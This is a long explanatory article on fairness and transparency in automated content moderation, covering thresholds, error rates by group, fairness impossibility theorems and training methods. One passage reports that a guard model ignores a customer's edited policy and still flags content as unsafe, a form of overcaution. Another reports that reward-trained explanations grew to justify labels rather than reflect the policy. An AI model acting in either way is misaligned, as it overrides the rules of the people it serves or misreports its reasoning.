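# Fairness and transparency in AI content moderation: what the evidence shows

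## How automated moderation decides, and what "fair" and "transparent" mean

Content moderation is the enforcement of an online platform's rules about what people may post. On the largest platforms, software has to make most of the judgements because there is too much content for people to review. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Critics, regulators and users want the software to be fair, which roughly means that its mistakes should not fall more heavily on some people than on others. They also want it to be transparent, so that people outside the company can find out what it does and why. Both words have several meanings, and a platform can be fair or transparent in one sense but not in another.

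### From upload to appeal

A classifier is a model that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. It might give a score of 0.86 for hate speech to a comment under a football video that contains an ethnic slur, where the slur is also the name one club's fans use for themselves. That score alone does not remove the comment. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes how an AI model first predicts whether a post is hate speech, and a different system then determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to human reviewers. The second system needs a threshold, the score above which it acts.

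Platforms often use more than one threshold. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes automatic removal when a violation is nearly certain and human review when it is less certain. Meta ranks the posts awaiting review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. It also trains the model on reviewers' decisions, so the model can learn mistakes that reviewers make consistently.

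Someone has to choose the thresholds. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on when a model should hand a case to a person, treats this choice as a trade-off between the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of human review. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scores are well calibrated, so that about 80% of posts scored 0.8 break the rule. The platform counts a wrongful removal as a cost of 5, a missed violation as 10 and a human review as 1, and reviewers never err. For a post with score *p*, leaving it up costs 10*p* on average and removing it costs 5(1 − *p*). Leaving it up therefore has the lowest cost below 0.1, removing it has the lowest cost above 0.8, and review has the lowest cost in between. The football comment, at 0.86, comes down without anyone reading it. If the platform instead counts a wrongful removal as 10, the upper threshold rises to 0.9 and the same comment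 goes to a reviewer, even though the model hasn't changed. Setting these costs requires a judgement about speech and harm that training data can't supply.

Other systems start from a target error rate. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system that catches low-quality items using a single threshold. Items below the threshold pass automatically, and everything else goes on towards human review. The operators set the threshold to meet a target miss rate, the share of violating items that get through, and they keep checking samples of the passed items.

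If the platform removes the comment, it should tell the writer. According to Raicu, Suzor and colleagues (2018) in *The Santa Clara Principles*, an adequate notice identifies the post, cites the specific clause it broke, and explains how the platform detected it and how to appeal. They consider an appeal meaningful if it is reviewed by a person who had no part in the original decision, the user can add information, and the user receives reasons they can understand. The football fan's appeal depends entirely on that added information, because nothing in the comment's wording distinguishes the nickname from the slur.

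### Learning from labels and reading the rules

Until recently, nearly all classifiers learned the rules indirectly. In the usual pipeline, described in *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), experts write guidelines, annotators apply them to a large set of posts, and the model adjusts its weights to fit the annotators' labels (a label is the human judgement of a post against which a classifier is trained and scored). As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier never sees the policy and infers a boundary from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common. Changing the rules therefore requires new labels and retraining, and *Policy-as-Prompt* notes that relabelling the old data is often impractical.

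A large language model can read the written policy each time it judges a post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta builds a prompt from an instruction, the policy and the post. The model then produces a passage of reasoning, a verdict and a probability. The team still tunes a threshold on that probability to reach a chosen error target. The sample prompt also includes the account's name, biography, stated country and follower count. These details may provide useful context, but they also make it possible for the author's identity to directly affect the decision.

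When a model reads the policy directly, a platform can change the policy by editing the text instead of retraining the model. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading model, and that the model takes so much time and computing power that it is hard to run on all content. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content the slower model reviews.

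It is also unclear how closely these models follow the written policy they are given. *LPG* (2026) reports a test that took examples that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and asked the model again. A model that judged by the written policy alone would now answer "safe" every time. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model (a language model trained to judge whether text is safe under a written policy), switched in only 36%. Larger models may do better, but the guard model's low rate suggests that safety training can instil a notion of "unsafe" that overrides the customer's rules. Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, concludes more generally that a policy in a prompt cannot fully govern what the model does. Models can also be too sensitive to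 how a policy is written. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that small changes in its wording or presentation can alter the decision on an unchanged post.

The reasoning a model generates needs the same caution when used as a source of transparency. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for reaching the correct label, its explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50. Training the model on worked examples beforehand kept the explanations fluent, but they were increasingly built to support the label and less grounded in the policy. The model's probabilities also became less useful. The reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model states it, so most scores fall near the two extremes and few posts get the intermediate scores that would prompt human review. The team proposes averaging over several runs of reasoning as one remedy. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking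 System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models, Jev and Laya, that accept written rules but return a probability directly, without generating reasoning. Jev's confidence helped identify decisions that needed review in several settings, though its calibration was inconsistent. Laya's was less useful for this.

### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix is a table that compares what the system did with what it should have done, whatever method produced the score. In this invented example, a classifier checks 10,000 posts, and 100 of them break the rule, a base rate of 1%.

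| | Breaks the rule | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 99 | 179 |
| Left up | 20 | 9,801 | 9,821 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Four measures come straight from the table:

- The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the system flags: 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. These errors are over-moderation.
- The miss rate is the share of rule-breaking posts that stay up: 20 out of 100, or 20%. These errors are under-moderation.
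- Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches, 80%. It is always one minus the miss rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rule: 80 out of 179, or about 45%.

Because acceptable posts outnumber violations by 99 to 1, a classifier that wrongly flags only one acceptable post in a hundred is still wrong about more than half of the posts it flags.

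Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not show this. Here it is 9,881 out of 10,000, or 98.8%. A classifier that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99%, because it would be right about all 9,900 acceptable posts. Real violations are often rarer than the 1% in this example. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates the prevalence of violations, meaning how much of what people view breaks a given rule. On Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, prevalence was 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. If the base rate in the example fell to 0.1% while the false-positive rate and the miss rate stayed the same, the system would catch 8 violations and wrongly flag about 100 acceptable posts, and precision would drop to 7%.

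The choice of denominator can therefore make the same system look excellent or mediocre. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that it had mistakenly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all the pieces of content people posted, and that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean a hundred million mistaken removals for every hundred billion items posted. Both figures cover the same removals, and neither measures the miss rate.

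All four measures also change with the threshold. A platform that lowered it might catch 90 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag 300 posts instead of 99. To compare classifiers independently of the threshold, researchers use the AUC, the chance that a random rule-breaking post scores above a random acceptable one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When a vendor or lab announces an improvement, it matters whether the classifier separates the two kinds of post better or only flags a different number of posts. Mazzoni and Failla found that showing Laya similar cases with their past decisions often changed how many posts it flagged without making it any better at telling acceptable posts from rule-breaking ones.

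### Fair to whom?

The totals in the table can also hide which group of authors is wrongly flagged more often. Suppose 9,000 of the acceptable posts come from one group and 900 from another, and that the 99 wrongful flags split 63 to 36. The overall false-positive rate is still 1%, but it is 0.7% for the larger group and 4% for the smaller, nearly six times as high. This is unfairness between groups, in which people who have broken no rule lose their posts more often because of how they write or what they write about.

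Suppose 60 of the 100 violations attack one group and 40 attack another, and the classifier misses 6 of the 60 and 14 of the 40. It then misses 10% of the attacks on the first group and 35% of the attacks on the second. This is unfairness between the groups that posts attack, and it harms readers, who may never have posted anything. A study of wrongful removals would not detect it.

The same group can have its own posts wrongly flagged and attacks on it left up. A classifier that treats the group's name as a sign of abuse will flag members who talk about themselves. If the platform responds by raising the threshold for every post containing the name, more of the attacks stay up. Mazzoni and Failla, reviewing earlier research, note that tests built around particular failures show classifiers relying on identity terms, a problem not visible in overall scores. They also note that classifiers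 can inherit annotators' biases against dialects.

Fairness between language communities involves both kinds of error, as well as things the table doesn't cover, such as whether any reviewer can read the appeal. In the Santa Clara Principles coalition's 2020–21 consultation, the Palestinian organisation 7amleh asked that companies reply in Arabic to users whose Arabic content they take down. Language coverage is a poor guide to this kind of fairness. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which sets out its move to more advanced models, Meta reports that the models cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. This means the models can return a verdict in those languages, but the figure doesn't measure how often the verdict is right in each one.

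### What outsiders can see

Transparency also comes in several kinds, and they differ in how much of the table they let an outsider fill in.

Users can learn the standard from published rules, but not what errors are made in applying it. Even the standard is less certain when language models moderate because, as Palla and colleagues observe, the prompt becomes a separate document from the policy that people read, and changes to it are hard to track. A notice explains a single decision to the affected user, who can then contest a wrongful removal but can't tell from the notice whether such removals fall mostly on one group.

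Raicu and colleagues asked for aggregate reports on the number of posts flagged and removed, broken down by rule, format, location and source of the flag. In the example, these reports would show the 179, but not that 99 of them were mistakes. Several groups noticed this gap during the later consultation. According to the Santa Clara Principles report, the Centre for Internet and Society in India wanted companies to publish their tools' error rates, and InternetLab in Brazil suggested giving moderators and the software the same sample of posts and publishing the comparison. A precision figure like the one Meta now publishes would show how many of the 179 were mistakes, but only for the platform as a whole.

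Platforms can disclose more by giving researchers access to data. With enough posts, researchers can label the content themselves and calculate error rates by group. Meta, for example, expanded access to its Meta Content Library in late 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The error rates researchers can calculate depend on which posts the data include. A collection limited to posts still on the platform would let them estimate how often moderation misses violating posts, but not how often it wrongly removes posts.

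In an independent audit, outsiders test the system itself. They can submit the same sentence with different group names, or inspect internal scores and thresholds. This is the most revealing kind of transparency, but it also depends most on the company's cooperation, unless a law compels it. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires several of these kinds of disclosure. Audits that a company runs on itself are useful, but the company chooses the tests and which results to publish.

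### A demand that keeps returning

Calls for fair and transparent moderation predate language models. The original Santa Clara Principles came out of a small workshop in California in February 2018. They called for companies to publish the number of posts removed and accounts suspended, notify affected users, and let them appeal. Twelve major companies endorsed the principles in 2019, including Apple, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Two years later, the Santa Clara Principles coalition reported that only Reddit had implemented them in full. A second version followed in December 2021. As New America's *The Santa Clara Principles 2.0* (2021) explains, it extended the principles from removals and suspensions to any enforcement action, including quietly ranking a post lower. It also called for companies to use automated removal only where they have high confidence in its quality and accuracy.

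The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation that helped to write both versions, has changed its position in the meantime. In April 2020, when the pandemic had sent many human moderators home, EFF called on platforms in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* (York and McSherry, 2020) to promise publicly that they would restore and expand human review once the crisis eased. That October, EFF noted that Facebook had still not said whether its shift to automation was temporary.

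By July 2026, York and McSherry had come to accept that automation is permanent (*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, 2026), and EFF now asks under what conditions companies should use it. They grant that it can spare moderators from horrific material and might in time reduce errors. But in recommendations published three days later, EFF still held that software should help human moderators, not replace them, and that people should decide appeals. The new recommendations mostly concern fairness. EFF calls for regular audits for bias, with particular attention to marginalised communities, conflict zones and languages with little training data. It also says lawmakers should avoid passing laws that in effect require automated moderation.

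The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, has taken up the question for language models. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on 1 October, invited public comments on how these systems compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, how they perform in languages with little training data, and how to test and audit them. The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, but that access is confidential, so for now the public has to rely on what the Board is allowed and willing to report.

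## What mathematics says about equal error rates

A platform that found unequal false-positive rates, like the 0.7% and 4% in the earlier example, could tell its engineers to equalise them. It would probably also want the classifier to catch the same share of violations in each group, and want a flag to be equally reliable whoever wrote the post. Each demand is reasonable on its own. But a few lines of arithmetic show that if one group breaks the rule more often than the other, a useful classifier can meet all three only if it never flags an acceptable post.

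### How the error rates are tied together

Take a group with *N* posts, of which a share *p* break the rule. The classifier catches *pN* × (1 − FNR) violations, where FNR is the miss rate. Precision, which statisticians call positive predictive value or PPV, fixes how many wrongful flags come with them: (1 − PPV)/PPV for each violation caught. At 80% precision that is 0.2/0.8, or one wrongful flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrongful flags, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* acceptable posts gives the false-positive rate:

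FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to analyse risk scores in criminal justice. The identity holds for any confusion matrix, whether the flags came from a neural network, a list of banned words or human moderators. If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false-positive rates must differ in proportion to *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that a post breaks the rule.

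In a hypothetical example, communities A and B each write 10,000 posts. In A, 10% of posts break the rule, and in B, 2% do. A classifier has 70% recall and 80% precision in both. In A, it catches 700 of 1,000 violations and wrongly flags 175 of 9,000 acceptable posts, or 1.94%. In B, it catches 140 of 200 violations and wrongly flags 35 of 9,800 acceptable posts, or 0.36%. An acceptable post in A is therefore 5.4 times as likely to be flagged as one in B. The table shows this outcome and two alternatives.

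| What is equal in both communities | Community | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and precision | A | 70% | 80% | 1.94% |
| | B | 70% | 80% | 0.36% |
| Recall and false-positive rate | A | 70% | 89% | 1% |
| | B | 70% | 59% | 1% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | A | 13% | 80% | 0.36% |
| | B | 70% | 80% | 0.36% |

If the platform fixes the false-positive rate at 1% for both, the classifier wrongly flags 90 posts in A and 98 in B. It correctly flags only 140 posts in B, so 41% of the flags there are now mistakes, against 11% in A. If the platform requires both equal false-positive rates and 80% precision in each, it has to leave up about 870 of A's 1,000 violations. It can't raise B's false-positive rate to 1.94% instead, because at 80% precision even a classifier that caught every violation in B would wrongly flag only 50 posts, a false-positive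 rate of 0.51%.

Higher precision shrinks the gap in absolute terms but does not change the ratio. At 99% precision and the same recall, the platform would remove about 7 acceptable posts in A instead of 175, and one or two in B. At 100% precision, both false-positive rates are zero and the conflict disappears. A platform can get closer to 100% by removing posts only when it is nearly certain, but it will usually catch fewer violations.

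The identity became famous through COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a higher-risk label, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because the two groups reoffended at different rates. Chouldechova showed that 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, and that with this difference, equal precision ruled out equal error rates.

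That does not make the whole gap inevitable. The difference in base rates multiplies the false-positive rate by about 1.6. The difference in recall, which was 72% for Black defendants and 52% for white defendants, multiplies it by about 1.4, and slightly higher precision for Black defendants reduces the product to the reported 1.9. The identity proves that some imbalance must exist, but its size and the rate in which it appears depend on the score and the threshold.

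### The same conflict in calibrated scores

Chouldechova's identity applies once a threshold has turned scores into decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves. In moderation terms, they asked for three things:

- Calibration within each group: the scores are calibrated in A and in B separately, not only across all posts together.
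- Balance for violations: rule-breaking posts receive the same average score in A as in B.
- Balance for acceptable posts: these too receive the same average score in both.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only when the groups have equal base rates or when prediction is perfect. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof, which can be applied to the two communities. A calibrated score must average the base rate in each community, 0.10 in A and 0.02 in B, so the averages differ by 0.08. Suppose violations average *v* and acceptable posts average *a* in both communities. The overall average is then 0.10*v* + 0.90*a* in A and 0.02*v* + 0.98*a* in B, a difference of 0.08 × (*v* − *a*). For that to equal 0.08, *v* − *a* must be 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every violation must score 1 and every acceptable post 0, which means prediction is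 perfect.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Perfect prediction isn't possible for ambiguous posts like the football comment. Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but a given classifier may still not satisfy them. A classifier could then satisfy them by giving every post the same score, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish between posts.

When an auditor submits sentences that differ only in the group they name, and the rule treats the groups alike, the base rates are equal by design. A platform therefore can't cite the theorem to excuse a gap found this way.

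Allowing small deviations from the three conditions does not help much either. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if the data come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction. The result applies to human judgement as well as software, so returning the work to human moderators would not avoid it.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee equal precision at a threshold, as Chouldechova points out, because the scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in each group. If the threshold is 0.8, and most flagged posts in A score 0.95 while most in B score just above 0.8, flags in B are wrong more often even though the scores are calibrated for both groups.

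### What equal error rates cost in accuracy

The conflict described so far is among fairness criteria, and a good classifier faces the same conflict as a mediocre one. How much accuracy a platform must give up to satisfy one chosen criterion is a separate question, although people often treat the two as a single "fairness trade-off".

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds, the criterion at the centre of the accuracy question, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A classifier satisfies it if every group has the same recall (the share of violations flagged) and the same false-positive rate (the share of acceptable posts flagged). Precision can still differ between groups. They also defined a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only that people who deserve the good outcome get it at the same rate in every group. For someone who posts, the good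 outcome is that the post stays up, so equal opportunity means equal false-positive rates.

Both criteria allow a perfectly accurate classifier. Hardt and colleagues contrast them with demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive decisions across groups regardless of the true labels. Under demographic parity, a classifier that removed all the violating posts and no others would count as unfair if those were 10% of posts in A and 2% in B.

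Their method changes the thresholds without retraining the model. Lowering a group's threshold raises both its recall and its false-positive rate, tracing a curve. To equalize false-positive rates, the platform picks a point on each group's curve with the same rate, which usually means a different threshold for each group. Equalized odds is harder because both groups must have the same recall as well as the same false-positive rate, and their curves may not cross at a point with acceptable error rates.

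Suppose the classifier works better on A's posts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches 70% of violations in A but only 60% in B. No threshold will raise B to 70% without more wrongful flags, so to equalize the rates the platform has to lower A's detection rate to 60%. It can do this by choosing between two thresholds at random for each post in A. Suppose the high threshold catches 55% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable posts, while the low one catches 80% and wrongly flags 3%. Applying the high threshold to 80% of posts and the low one to the rest gives exactly 60% and 1%. The platform now misses 100 more of A's 1,000 violations, and nobody in B has gained anything directly. A post in A that scores between the two thresholds has a one-in-five chance of being removed, and the platform could not honestly give its author any reason except the random draw.

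Hardt and colleagues accept this and defend it as an incentive. Performance under equalized odds depends on the group the classifier predicts worst, so a company that wants better results has to collect better data on that group. Experiments by Matsui Smola and Smola on income and court data are consistent with this. In all 30 of their tests, making error rates exactly equal did not reduce predictive power for the harder-to-predict group.

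The best-known estimate of how much fairness constraints reduce profit comes from lending. Hardt and colleagues took 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and calculated the profit of a lender who breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. A single threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the profit from the best unconstrained thresholds. Equal opportunity, which equalises one error rate, earned 92.8%. Equalized odds, which equalises both, earned 80.2%, and demographic parity earned 69.8%. The ranking is more useful for moderation than the percentages, which depend on the groups, the scores and the cost of a bad loan.

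Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, calculate the loss from imposing demographic parity or equal opportunity, though not full equalized odds. A fairness constraint causes a loss only when it changes a decision, and the loss from each change is the distance between the post's probability of breaking the rule and the removal threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, leaving up a post at 0.82 adds a loss of 0.02, and leaving up one at 0.95 adds 0.15. The overall loss is the average of these distances over all posts, counting zero where the decision stays the same.

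The accuracy lost to a fairness constraint therefore depends on how closely a post's probability of breaking the rule is related to its probability of coming from a particular group. If the two are nearly unrelated, the most accurate classifier is already close to fair, and the constraint causes little or no loss. If the same features predict both, the constraint changes decisions on posts far from the threshold. Menon and Williamson also prove that, when fairness is measured as a difference between groups, each further step toward fairness reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

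Their formulas also cover the case where a platform doesn't know an author's group, which is often true in practice. When the group is known, the best policy for demographic parity is a fixed threshold for each group, say 0.75 for B and 0.85 for A. When it is unknown, the threshold depends on the estimated probability that the author belongs to each group. A post with an estimated 70% chance of coming from A would get a threshold of 0.82. This requires a second model that guesses authors' group from their posts, and many of those authors would object to that more than to the original disparity.

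### Why a longer checklist does not settle it

The main theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola, from May 2026, shows that a platform cannot prove its system fair by testing a finite list of criteria, however long. They represent the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space that can have infinitely many dimensions. Each fairness criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and the system passes if the answer is zero. A finite list checks only some directions, so if the groups differ at all, a system can pass every test on the list and still fail another one. This holds even when base rates are equal, so it is a separate problem from the conflicts above. They call this problem insufficiency and the conflicts incompatibility.

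The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because "fair" here means that no criterion could detect any difference between the groups' data. Two communities that write about different subjects will always differ in some way, but perhaps only on a criterion nobody has a reason to care about. If the tester chooses the criteria well, the remaining difference also shrinks as more are added to the list. On the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after the best two criteria. But "best" means the directions in which the data vary most, which may not be the ones that matter to the people affected.

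The same paper has a result on the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy that is easier to apply. For remove-or-keep decisions, it sets a minimum for the sum of the gap in removal rates between the groups and the larger of their gaps in recall and false-positive rate. That minimum is the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. With 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate in both communities, it is 0.08 × 0.69, or 5.5 percentage points. Because the error rates are equal, the whole gap appears in removals, and the platform takes down 7.9% of A's posts and 2.4% of B's. Readers can't tell from removal counts by group whether error rates are equal without also knowing the base rates.

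### Fair scores and fair decisions

The impossibility results apply calibration and equal error rates to the same output, either the score or the decision. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) instead require calibrated scores and equal error rates in the decisions. They prove that a single cutoff for everyone can sometimes meet both requirements.

Suppose moderation decisions in both communities have 70% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Of the flagged posts, 89% break the rule in A and 59% in B. Of the posts left up, about 3% do in A and 0.6% in B. Each post can then be scored by the share of rule-breaking posts among those in its community that received the same decision. Flagged posts score 0.89 in A and 0.59 in B, and posts left up score 0.03 in A and 0.006 in B. These scores are calibrated by construction, and a cutoff of 0.5 in both communities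 reproduces the equal-error decisions exactly.

The method fails at a cutoff of 0.8 because B's flagged posts score only 0.59. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that, in general, precision in every group must reach the cutoff, and the share of violating posts among those left up must fall below it. To use 0.8 at the same recall, the platform would need a classifier that wrongly flagged no more than 0.36% of acceptable posts in each community. The reconciliation is therefore hardest at the high cutoffs that platforms use for automatic removal, and better data makes it easier.

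The two-value scores above lose a lot of information. Reich and Vijaykumar's algorithm keeps scores as accurate as the constraints permit, and they used it to remove the error gap in COMPAS while preserving calibration. They also simulated a lender choosing between applicants with more and less education. The most accurate scores approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants in the more educated group and 66.1% in the other, with a loss of 0.517 on their scale. Equalising approvals at 72.7% raised the loss to 0.532, and also requiring calibration did not raise it further. Dropping sensitive features, a common attempt at fairness, raised the loss to 0.591 and lowered the approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8%.

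Chouldechova's identity still holds. Precision differs between the groups, at 89% and 59% here, and equal error rates still reduce accuracy somewhat.

### Whether unequal false-positive rates are unfair

If a platform can't satisfy every criterion, it matters which ones actually measure fairness. In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Long (2020) argues that equal false-positive rates do not measure it. On this view, a fair procedure uses its threshold to give proper weight to each person's interest in avoiding a wrong decision. If wrongful removal is equally bad for everyone, everyone should face the same threshold on calibrated scores. Equalising false-positive rates would generally mean removing a post from one group while leaving up an equally risky post from another.

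Long illustrates this with a teacher who grades two sections of a class. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 papers that deserve an A in Section 1 and to 4 in Section 2. These mistakes make up 20% of the Bs in each section, since the teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2. But they affect 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A in Section 1 (10%) and 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%). A student in Section 2 with a wrong grade can complain about the mistake. Long argues that the gap between the sections gives the student no further complaint, because it reflects who else is in the section. The teacher applied the same rubric to every paper, and the student would have got the same grade in Section 1.

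Long does allow different thresholds when mistakes hurt one group more. Pretrial detention may do more damage in Black communities, for instance, which could justify a higher bar for detaining Black defendants. That reason would hold even if base rates were equal.

Reich and Vijaykumar's construction equalises false-positive rates with a calibrated score and a single cutoff. This reveals a gap in Long's argument, which treats different thresholds as the only way to do so. But the construction processes each group's scores separately before applying the cutoff, so group membership still affects the outcome. Someone persuaded by the grading example would probably object to that too.

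In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that neither calibration nor equal error rates is always the right criterion. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which requires, among other things, that a practice leave members of a socially significant group worse off. They describe a recommendation system whose uncalibrated scores leave one group worse off, and another case in which uncalibrated scores harm neither group because the error rates are equal. An example that supports one criterion therefore doesn't show that it applies in every case. They also review the argument that calibration concerns what to believe about people, while error rates concern how to treat them.

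Long's argument is persuasive where its conditions hold, but in moderation there is often reason to doubt that they do. The argument assumes that scores mean the same thing in each group. A classifier that treats a group's name as a sign of abuse breaks that assumption, and the group's higher false-positive rate is then a symptom of unequal treatment on Long's own terms. The practical test is whether the gap remains after accounting for base rates and whether the scores are calibrated for each group.

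Even a full set of error rates can fail to show why a classifier makes its errors. Hardt and colleagues construct two lending scenarios, one where the most accurate score relies on something merely associated with race, such as the languages spoken at home, and another where it relies on income, which directly affects repayment. The labels, groups and scores have the same statistical pattern in both scenarios, so no test based only on these three can distinguish them. A moderation classifier that reacts to dialect could likewise produce the same error table as one that reacts to abuse. To tell which it is, an auditor has to examine what the classifier responds to, for example by changing a post's dialect while keeping its meaning.

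### When the accuracy cost is an illusion

Biased labels can make fairness and accuracy appear to conflict. Researchers usually measure accuracy against labels, so a fairer classifier can score lower for correctly disagreeing with them. Suppose annotators mark 100 of 1,000 posts as violations, but 30 of those are acceptable posts in a dialect they misread. A classifier that copies the annotators scores 100% against the labels and 97% against the truth. For a classifier that removes only the 70 real violations, those scores are reversed.

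*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) studied this by adding controlled amounts of bias to data and then scoring the classifiers with the bias taken into account. In these experiments, fairness and accuracy often improved together. In the published reviews from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer objected that all the experiments in the submitted version used synthetic data and that the method assumed its unlabelled data were fair. The second objection matters for content moderation because a platform rarely has a sample it knows to be fair.

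Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion by proof in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They show that for any biased data, there are ideal distributions on which a classifier can be both optimally fair and optimally accurate, even though the same classifier shows a trade-off on the biased data. An observed trade-off therefore need not be real. But the proof doesn't show that the ideal distributions match the world, so a platform can't assume that better labels would remove its own trade-off.

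Whether a correction works also depends on the kind of bias in the data. *How to be fair?* (2024) revisits the experiments by Wick and colleagues and separates label bias, where the judgements are wrong, from selection bias, where the sample is unrepresentative. Reweighing, a common correction that makes some examples count more in training, dealt with selection bias but failed against label bias. Selection bias also distorts the measurement of fairness. A model trained to equalise rates of positive decisions looked fair on the skewed sample, but this did not show how it would do on representative data. Moderation data can have both problems, since annotators misjudge posts and often see only those that someone has already flagged.

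The identity also holds for correct labels, but better labels could change the base rates that go into it. If community A's true base rate were 4% and annotators had inflated it to 10%, equal recall and precision would require A's false-positive rate to be twice B's with correct labels, compared with 5.4 times B's with the biased labels.

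## Experiments in training fairer classifiers

The theorems limit what any classifier can do, but it takes experiments to estimate how much accuracy a real one loses when its developers train it to treat groups alike. Researchers train a model once in the ordinary way and once with a fairness goal, then test both versions on posts left out of training. Most of these experiments use public collections of English posts and models much smaller than the language models now entering moderation, so the patterns matter more than the exact percentages.

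Early attempts mostly changed the data or adjusted a finished model's output, leaving the training procedure alone. *Fairly Accurate* (Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that changed the data, for example by adding copies of posts with the gendered words swapped. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) adjusted the output of more than a dozen language models, using the method of Hardt and colleagues and a newer one that allows partial corrections. In a favourable case, which compared posts that mention religion with posts that don't, an adjustment halved the violation of equalized odds and reduced accuracy by 2%. They also found that fairness could keep improving with more training data after accuracy had levelled off, so a team that tracked only accuracy could stop collecting data too early.

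### Training for equal accuracy

A classifier learns through many small adjustments to its weights, each of which lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are. Accuracy can't serve as the loss because a tiny adjustment usually changes no decisions, so accuracy stays the same and doesn't show which adjustments would help. The difference in accuracy between two groups has the same problem, so developers who want to reduce that difference need a substitute that changes smoothly with the weights.

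Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, propose one called Group Accuracy Parity, or GAP. It starts from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. A toxic post with score *s* adds −ln *s* to the loss, and an acceptable post adds −ln(1 − *s*). A toxic post that scores 0.9 therefore adds about 0.1, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. The next step weights the posts so that the rarer label counts for more, which gives the weighted cross-entropy, WCE. GAP calculates this separately for each group and squares the difference:

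GAP = (WCE₁ − WCE₀)²

GAP is zero when the classifier has the same loss on both groups, even if it performs badly on both. Gupta and colleagues therefore add GAP to the ordinary loss as a penalty.

GAP does not correspond one-to-one with the difference in accuracy between groups, although the paper describes it that way. Suppose each group has two toxic posts, and the classifier flags any post that scores above 0.5. In one group both posts score 0.6, and the classifier catches both. In the other they score 0.9 and 0.4, and it misses the second. The average loss is 0.51 in both groups, so GAP is zero, but accuracy is 100% in one group and 50% in the other. With thousands of posts such differences may largely cancel out, and in the experiments GAP did track the accuracy gap closely.

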